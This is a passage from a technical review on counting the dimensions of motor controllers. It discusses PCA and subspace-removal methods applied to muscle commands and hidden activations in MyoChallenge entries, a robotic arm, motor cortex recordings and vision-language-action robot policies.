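The table-tennis entries in MyoChallenge 2025 reached similar success rates with very different command spaces. Wang and colleagues report these results from 100 trials under the harder conditions:

| Team | How the network controls the 273 muscles | Balls returned | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActingAI | 32 joint targets, converted into muscle commands | 64% | 0.13 |
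| BioSyn | 140 synergies for the hand, arm and trunk | 60% | 0.13 |
| LNSGroup | Muscle commands without learned synergies | 61% | 0.85 |

The differences in balls returned are too small to rank the approaches, since each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The controllers from the two teams that reduced the number of commands used much less effort than the others. BioSyn's team attributes its controller's low effort partly to synergies, which make similar muscles act together and reduce the activity of opposing ones. But the teams also used different rewards and training algorithms, so the number of commands may not explain the whole difference.

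ActingAI's method, Diff-Muscle, is the clearest case of good performance with few commands. Its network chooses a target position for each of 32 joint movements. A fixed controller then compares the targets with the body's current position and computes the muscle activations. The team argues that reducing 273 numbers to 32 loses no information, because joint angles and their rates of change determine everything else about the body.

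Few commands can be enough only if something else sets how hard opposing muscles pull against each other. In the joint with two opposing muscles, the movement determines the difference between their activations but not the part they share. The fixed controller has to set the shared part, and the network can't make the joint stiffer without moving it. Returning 64% of the balls evidently didn't require that ability.

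The fixed controller also handles fast corrections. If the ball's impact pushes the arm off course, the muscle activations change at once, even if the 32 targets stay the same. The muscle commands can therefore vary in many more than 32 directions. PCA or CSI would probably give a much higher count for the muscle commands than for the joint targets, although both describe the same controller. Whether 32 commands are enough depends on how much of the work the fixed controller does between the network and the muscles.

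LNSGroup found that DynSyn couldn't directly solve the table-tennis task. Two of the team's members had helped to develop DynSyn, so inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain the failure. The result suggests that synergies that work in one task may not work in another. But CrossQ, the algorithm the team used in its successful entry, also failed without enough guidance about the task. It succeeded after the team added a model of the ball's flight, detailed rewards and separate controllers for forehand and backhand. The failure would be stronger evidence against grouping muscles if DynSyn had received the same help.

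BioSyn's 140 synergies also far outnumber the four or so that researchers have proposed for human walking. One hundred of the 140 control the trunk, which has 210 muscles. A controller can use synergies and still need many commands.

### One number and nineteen components

Part of the disagreement arises because the simplification hypothesis is about the number of independent choices a controller makes, whereas PCA and CSI count straight directions in the space of commands.

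Suppose twenty muscles fire one at a time in a fixed, repeating sequence. At step 7, for example, muscle 7 receives a command of 1 and the others receive 0. A single number, the position in the sequence, specifies the commands to all twenty muscles.

Each muscle is active for one step in twenty, so its mean command is 0.05 and its variance is 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0475. Two muscles are never active together, so their covariance is 0 − 0.05² = −0.0025. The covariance matrix is therefore

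C = 0.05 I − 0.0025 J,

where I is the identity matrix and every entry of J is 1. For any direction whose weights add up to zero, J contributes nothing and the eigenvalue is 0.05. There are 19 such directions at right angles to one another. In the remaining direction, which weights all muscles equally, the eigenvalue is 0.05 − 20 × 0.0025 = 0, because the twenty commands always add up to 1.

PCA therefore finds 19 components, each with 5.3% of the variance. Eighteen of them account for only 94.7%, so the variance dimension at a 95% threshold is 19, even though the controller makes only one choice.

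CSI gives the same result. If it keeps k of the 19 components, the muscle that should fire receives an average command of (k + 1)/20.

| Components kept | Average command to the muscle that should fire |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.95 |
| 19 | 1.00 |

The commands still add up to 1, so whatever the correct muscle loses goes to the others. If the task fails unless every muscle reaches 0.99 when its turn comes, the functional dimension is 19. Re-optimising within a straight subspace wouldn't lower it, because no such subspace with fewer than 19 dimensions contains the required commands.

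This is because the twenty commands lie along a path that keeps turning in new directions. One number gives a position on the path, but a flat subspace needs many dimensions to contain the whole path. Mathematicians call such a path or surface a manifold. A controller can follow the path with one number if it has a non-linear rule that turns the number into a command, here "activate the muscle at this position".

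The number of PCA components needed to describe the path depends on how sharply the muscles switch on and off. Suppose each muscle's command instead rises and falls smoothly over the whole cycle, as 0.5 + 0.5 cos(θ − θᵢ), where θ is the position in the cycle and θᵢ is where muscle i's command peaks. The position is still a single number, but PCA now finds only two components. A kick or a catch, which needs short, timed bursts, could therefore need more components than a smooth movement even if it involves no more independent choices.

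A high CSI count is therefore compatible with simplification. The penalty-kick controller has 120 components, but it may not have made 120 independent choices. An engineer who wants to remove or limit action dimensions still needs the CSI count, because the sequence in the example fails if any of its 19 components is removed, however simply the controller generates it.

### Counting along a curve

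A count of a controller's independent choices is meaningful only if it includes how the commands change when the situation changes. Within a single recorded run, the time since the start is enough to specify every command, so a count based on one run would make every controller one-dimensional.

Suppose the controller that activates twenty muscles in sequence also adjusts the strength of each burst to correct for disturbances. It now sets two quantities, position in the sequence and burst strength, but PCA on all the commands finds 20 components. Running PCA separately on the commands recorded at each position finds only one component, the strength. Running it separately at each point in a stride would show how many independent adjustments a walking controller makes at that point. An and colleagues' hand tasks showed a similar effect on a coarser scale, since each task alone needed fewer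 components than all eleven together.

The simulator can introduce curvature, as it does for the walking controller in *SAR*. The controller's network sets 20 numbers, but the simulator passes each muscle's command x through an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^(−5(x − 0.5))), to obtain a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one synergy sends a command s to one muscle and s/2 to another. As s rises from 0 to 0.5, the second muscle's value rises 0.35 times as much as the first's, but as s rises from 0.5 to 1, it rises 0.65 times as much. Because this ratio changes, PCA needs two components for one synergy. An analyst could therefore find more than 20 components in the muscle activity, even though the network sets only 20 numbers.

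To count dimensions along a curved surface, one could replace the flat projection in CSI with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each command into k numbers and rebuilds it from them. The body would receive only the rebuilt command, and the smallest k that preserved performance would be a curved version of the functional dimension. The filter in *MSK-Bench* comes close to this, but the test would have to remove its tolerance for small departures. The decoder, the part of the network that rebuilds the command, would also have to work without information about the state of the muscles. Otherwise, it could act as a second controller and compensate for what the compression lost.

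An autoencoder trained to minimise average squared error would still tend to drop small but important corrections, for the same reason PCA does. If performance fell, the analyst wouldn't know whether the task needed more numbers or the autoencoder had kept the wrong ones. Training it on the task's reward would address this, but would test what a modified controller can do instead of what the original one relied on.

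How much curvature matters in real controllers is an open question. The curve-following methods that Yan and colleagues tried did no better than PCA, which is reason to doubt that curvature explains most of the small components in hand postures. But postures change smoothly, while muscle commands can switch on and off much more abruptly.

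## Principal components of a controller's hidden activations

A network turns each observation into hidden activations, the outputs of its internal units, before it produces a command. Analysts often run PCA on these activations too. Hidden activity can affect the body only through the commands, so a hidden component's variance is an even less direct guide to performance than a command component's variance.

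### From hidden activity to commands

Suppose the network's last layer is linear, so the command is a = Wh + b, where h is the vector of hidden activations, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant. If the hidden activity moves one unit along a direction v of length one, the command moves by Wv. Let the hidden principal components be vᵢ, with variances sᵢ. The hidden covariance matrix is then Σ sᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and the covariance matrix of the commands is

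W(Σ sᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ)Wᵀ = Σ sᵢ(Wvᵢ)(Wvᵢ)ᵀ.

The diagonal of this matrix adds up to the total command variance:

total command variance = Σ sᵢ‖Wvᵢ‖².

Each hidden component therefore contributes its own variance times the squared length of Wvᵢ. The order can easily reverse between the hidden layer and the commands, as in this example with three components:

| Hidden component | Variance | Share of hidden variance | Length of Wv | Contribution to command variance | Share of command variance |
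|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9% | 0.5 | 0.2250 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1% | 3 | 0.9000 | 78% |

An analyst who kept the first two components would retain 99% of the hidden variance but only 22% of the command variance.

Some directions in the hidden activations have no immediate effect on the controller's commands. When a linear layer maps 512 activations to 12 commands, there are at least 500 independent directions along which the activations can vary by any amount without changing the current commands.

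A large contribution to command variance doesn't guarantee a large effect on performance either. If a hidden component drives two equally strong opposing muscles by the same amount, Wv may be long while the joint's torque stays the same. Under the earlier formula for small changes, with H as the curvature of the loss, removing a hidden component costs about

½sᵢ(Wvᵢ)ᵀH(Wvᵢ).

The size of hidden activity is also partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves its effect on every command the same, but raises its variance a hundredfold and may move it to the top of the PCA ranking.

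### Directions that act later

In a feedforward network, which computes its hidden activity afresh from each observation, a direction in the last hidden layer with Wv = 0 never matters. An analyst could remove it and every command would stay the same. A recurrent network also feeds its hidden activity back into itself. In the simplest, linear case,

h(t + 1) = Ah(t) + Bo(t),

where o is the observation. A disturbance v becomes Aⁿv after n steps and changes the command by WAⁿv, even if the observations stay the same.

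For example, a controller might have two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and a single command equal to h₁. At each step, h₁ becomes 0.5h₁ + h₂, and h₂ becomes 0.5h₂. The table shows how much the command changes after a disturbance of size 1 to either unit.

| Steps later | Disturbance to h₁ | Disturbance to h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

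Although h₂ has no immediate effect, it has a larger overall effect than h₁. The squared changes, summed over all steps, are 2.96 for h₂ and 1.33 for h₁. Balanced truncation uses the same sum to measure later consequences, or observability.

*When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* averages it over all the directions that have no immediate effect. The result, which the paper calls the prospective potency of the nullspace, is

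α = tr(C⊥QC⊥ᵀ) / (N − 2).

Here Q is the observability Gramian, the rows of C⊥ are the silent directions, and N − 2 is their number in a network with N units and two outputs. The paper uses α to predict how much a network will prepare before it moves. The simulated motor cortex of Kao and colleagues relies on the same property.

Other disturbances fade before they affect behavior. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to navigate mazes and play simple video games. Once a network had adapted to a task, its hidden activity settled into a repeating loop and quickly returned to it after a disturbance. Briefly removing a component from such a network could therefore look harmless even if removing it permanently would be harmful.

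### Inside the controller of a robotic arm

In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues at Peking University (2026) built a physical arm moved by 12 artificial muscles, which contract when an electric current heats them. The tip of the arm can move in three dimensions, so the arm has many more actuators than the task needs. A network with a linear input layer, 512 recurrent units and a linear output layer sets the 12 currents. They trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, and it then controlled the real arm with an average reaching error below 5 millimetres.

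Chen and colleagues also ran an inactivation test on the physical arm, disabling one muscle, two muscles in different layers, or three in the same layer. The other muscles compensated without retraining, and the error stayed below 5 millimetres. These tests cover only a few combinations, but they show that a frozen controller can lose a quarter of its actuators and still reach accurately.

Their main question was about rotation. When an animal reaches, the activity of its motor cortex tends to trace spirals in the space of neural activity, and researchers disagree about what these rotations do. The arm's network produced similar spirals in its recurrent units. To find them, Chen and colleagues used jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotation instead of variance:

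1. Reduce the 512 hidden activations to their first 30 principal components, X.
2. Calculate how fast each component changes, Ẋ.
3. Find the matrix M that best fits Ẋ = MX, allowing only skew-symmetric matrices, which describe pure rotation.
4. Take the plane in which M rotates the activity most strongly. Two perpendicular directions, jPC1 and jPC2, span this plane.

To find what they call the output-potent subspace, they instead fitted a linear regression that predicts the target error, the vector between the arm's tip and its target, from hidden activity. They then took the leading singular vectors of the regression weights, which are the hidden directions that best predict the error.

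The name "output-potent" is somewhat misleading, because this method finds directions that carry information about the target, whether or not they drive the muscles. It doesn't use the output weights W. The target error has three coordinates, so the subspace has at most three dimensions, whereas the output layer can respond to as many as 12. Much of the activity that directly sets the currents could therefore lie outside the subspace.

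The principal angles between the two subspaces were between 60° and 80°. These angles don't show that training kept the subspaces apart, because unrelated subspaces are also far from parallel when there are many dimensions. If the comparison took place within the 30 components, a randomly oriented plane would typically make angles of about 67° and 81° with a three-dimensional subspace. In the full space of 512 activations, the typical angles would be about 85° and 88°.

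Chen and colleagues report an R² of 0.8 to 0.9 for the output-potent subspace and below 0.15 for the rotational one, and describe the second figure as a small fraction of "the variance". According to their methods, R² measures how well each subspace predicts the target error and the speed towards the target on trials left out of the fitting. The low figure probably means that the rotational activity carries little information about the target. It doesn't show how much of the hidden activity is rotational. The high figure is less surprising because the researchers chose the output-potent subspace for its ability to predict the target error.

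To find out what the rotation does, the researchers set the recurrent units to the jPC1 pattern, held them there for 60 steps and watched the arm. The arm moved roughly at right angles to the reach direction, and they suggest that rotation helps to correct the path sideways. The angle was further from 90° in a version with only three control channels. Randomly chosen directions in three-dimensional space also average 90° from a given line, and half of them lie between 60° and 120°, so the strength of the evidence depends on how tightly the measured angles cluster around 90°.

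### Pruning units and removing a subspace

Chen and colleagues then tested whether accurate reaching depends on the units behind the rotation. They gave each unit u a score,

S = L × C,

where L is the length of the unit's weights on jPC1 and jPC2, and C measures how closely its activity follows the phase of the rotation. They cut connections to or from the highest-scoring units and tested the network without retraining.

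Reaching error rose more than it did when the researchers pruned units at random. The main text and methods give neither the number of units pruned nor the increase in error in millimetres, so it's unclear whether the arm became slightly less precise or missed its targets. The results mention only cutting the output connections, but the methods describe setting both input and output weights to zero. Cutting a unit's outputs prevents it from driving the muscles directly. Cutting its inputs as well deprives it of sensory information, which can change what it passes on to other recurrent units.

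Pruning units differs from removing the rotational subspace because a unit usually contributes to many directions at once. Suppose two units have activities h₁ and h₂, and the rotation lies along (1, 1)/√2. Pruning the first unit removes half of the squared weight of this direction, but also half of the squared weight of (1, −1)/√2, which is unrelated to the rotation. Removing only the rotational direction would leave (1, −1)/√2 unchanged.

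Pruning random units controls for the number of units pruned, but perhaps not for how much the pruning disturbs the commands. If a unit's activity has variance s and its output weights have length w, cutting its outputs causes a change in the commands with total variance s × w². Units that rank high for rotation may have activity that varies more than average, or stronger output weights. A stricter control would prune other units with the same s × w².

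Two further tests would remove the rotation alone. Let R contain jPC1 and jPC2 as columns, and let m be the mean hidden activity. One test changes only what the output layer receives:

a = W[h − RRᵀ(h − m)] + b.

The recurrent units continue as before, so this removes only the rotation's direct effect on the muscles. The second test also passes the altered activity back to the recurrent units, which removes delayed effects too. If only the second test harmed reaching, the rotation would affect reaching through later activity. The recurrent units in this controller are LSTM units, which keep a separate memory called the cell state, so an experimenter would also have to decide whether to alter that.

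Another of their experiments comes closer to removing a subspace. They approximated the network's dynamics with a linear system and removed its leading dynamical modes, which are patterns of activity that grow, fade or oscillate together. Performance fell substantially, although these modes were not strongly aligned with the output-potent directions. This is some evidence that activity with little immediate effect on the output can matter to a controller. They again give no figure for the loss in the main text.

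### Two comparisons with motor cortex

In a 2023 preprint, *A distinct neural activity subspace for direct motor cortical influence on muscles*, Koh, Ma and colleagues compared neural activity that correlates with movement to activity that causes it. They silenced part of the motor cortex in eight climbing mice with 25-millisecond pulses of light and recorded four muscles in one forelimb. The muscles began to respond about 10 milliseconds after the light came on, too soon for the mice to have changed their behaviour much.

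The researchers estimate that the cortex affected the wrist extensor in 73% of the muscle activity states they mapped, but the elbow extensor in only 22%. The size of the effect correlated only weakly with how active a muscle was (median correlation 0.22). In three of the mice, they also recorded neurons and found that the patterns of activity that varied with this influence differed substantially from those that varied with muscle activity itself. An analyst who looked only for neural components that resemble muscle activity would therefore miss much of what drives the muscles. But the light silenced the whole area at once, so the experiment didn't test the effect of removing any single pattern.

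In the 2025 preprint *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in another. The monkeys pushed on a fixed handle to make an icon follow a path on a screen, a task with only one physical dimension. Yet explaining 90% of the variance in motor cortex activity took more than 75 principal components, compared with four for the motor units in the muscles.

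The researchers propose that the cortex switches between many specialised patterns of activity, even when producing the same force. If so, the direction that sets the force should account for little of the total variance, because most of the activity would serve internal computation. This matches the readout formula, in which a small s can have a large effect if Wv is long. The recordings support the idea that motor cortex activity has many dimensions, but they don't show how the force would change if activity along the low-variance directions were removed.

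### Dormant pathways

Removing a hidden direction can push the body into unfamiliar states. Unlike removing a command, it may also make later layers respond in ways they never do in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such responses can mislead researchers who use activation patching, a method that copies activity along a chosen direction from one run of a network into another.

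A version of the paper's example has three hidden units and an input x:

| Hidden unit | Normal activity | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | x | 1 |

The output is 2h₂ + h₃ = x, and all of it comes from h₃ because h₂ is always zero, despite its weight of 2. The unit h₁ carries the same information as h₃ but has no connection to the output.

Removing the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 subtracts the activity's component along v, which is x/√2. This changes h₁ from x to x/2 and h₂ from 0 to −x/2, so the output becomes 2(−x/2) + x = 0. The network seems to depend completely on v, although v doesn't include h₃. This happens because removing v makes h₂ depend on h₁, and h₂ then cancels the signal from h₃. Patching along v is just as misleading, since it has the same effect on the output as patching h₃.

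The paper recommends splitting the direction into a part that can't affect the output and a part that can, then repeating the patch with only the second part. In the example, that part is h₂ alone. Since h₂ is always zero, copying its value from another run doesn't change the output, so the original effect was an artefact. If the effect had remained, that would have been evidence against a dormant pathway. The paper also suggests comparing how much normal activity varies along each part.

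PCA offers some protection against activating dormant pathways. If a hidden direction never varies, every component with any variance is perpendicular to it, so removing those components can't activate it. In the example, the only component with any variance is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which doesn't involve h₂. Random directions are a sensible control when an analyst alters the commands, but removing them inside a network can activate dormant pathways and make random removal look more harmful than it should. Directions found by searching for the largest effect on the output carry the same risk.

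### Interventions in robot policies

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on simulated tasks with a robot arm. They replaced the activations of one layer with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of learned features, and then let the robot continue the task.

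| Layer replaced | Variance kept | Normal success | Success with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At OpenVLA's layer 16, a reconstruction that lost 0.1% of the variance made every attempt fail. But π0.5 worked as well as before with a reconstruction that lost about 4% of the variance in its action expert, the part that generates movements. Among these five layers, the most accurate reconstructions led to the worst performance.

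This is strong evidence that retained variance is a poor guide to performance, but it doesn't test a chosen subspace. The autoencoder's errors may be spread over many directions, and they can add false activity as well as remove real activity. Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures partly to the fact that it chooses each of an action's seven numbers from 256 fixed values, so a slight error can make it choose the wrong one. The robot often stopped moving, and since the camera image then stayed the same, it never recovered. π0.5 produces continuous movements, which seem to tolerate small errors better.

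Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found the same fragility in OpenVLA, where inserting a sparse autoencoder reduced success to zero at every layer except the last. They also show that π0.5 isn't robust to every kind of loss. It represents a sequence of actions with 50 activation vectors. When the researchers averaged these vectors before reconstructing them, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction had an R² above 0.95. Averaging erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. If the R² was calculated on the averaged vectors, it doesn't measure the information lost by averaging.

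Jin and colleagues also compared individual directions using disturbances of equal size, which command-level experiments have rarely done. At each step, they pushed the activations of π0.5's action expert the same distance along one of several directions. For the PCA direction, they used whichever of the 64 largest components best tracked events such as grasping, and they chose the random direction from 64 candidates in the same way.

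| Direction disturbed | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 77.0% |
| Principal component | 79.5% |
| Single hidden unit | 83.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |

The principal component mattered more than the random direction, so large components can be important even after accounting for their size. But in OpenVLA's layer 31, none of the disturbances had a clear effect. The test pushed activity along each direction rather than removing it. It also included no low-variance components, so it can't show how those compare.

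Testing features one at a time can also miss a dependence inside a network. In the vision-language part of π0.5, removing any single tested feature barely changed the success rate, but removing 16 random features at once from its first layer reduced the rate from 97.8% to 8.0% in one group of tasks. Some of these features may substitute for each other, or removing 16 at once may disturb the network much more.

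*AVL-JEPA* (2026) comes closest to removing the leading principal components of hidden activity. It studies world models, networks that predict the consequences of possible actions so that a planner can choose between them. The researchers erased the top k components in two such models and measured the change in regret, or how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. In the AVL model, regret rose by 0.021 with one component erased and by 0.061 with five. Erasing random subspaces of the same size always added less than 0.015, so the model depended on the top components in particular.

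In the other model, LEWM, erasing up to five components changed regret by only about 0.01, and erasing 20 lowered it by 0.042, so the model made better choices without its largest components. The paper attributes this to irrelevant variation that dominates those components. Both models performed the same navigation task, so an analyst can't determine from the task alone whether the leading hidden components are useful, dispensable or harmful.
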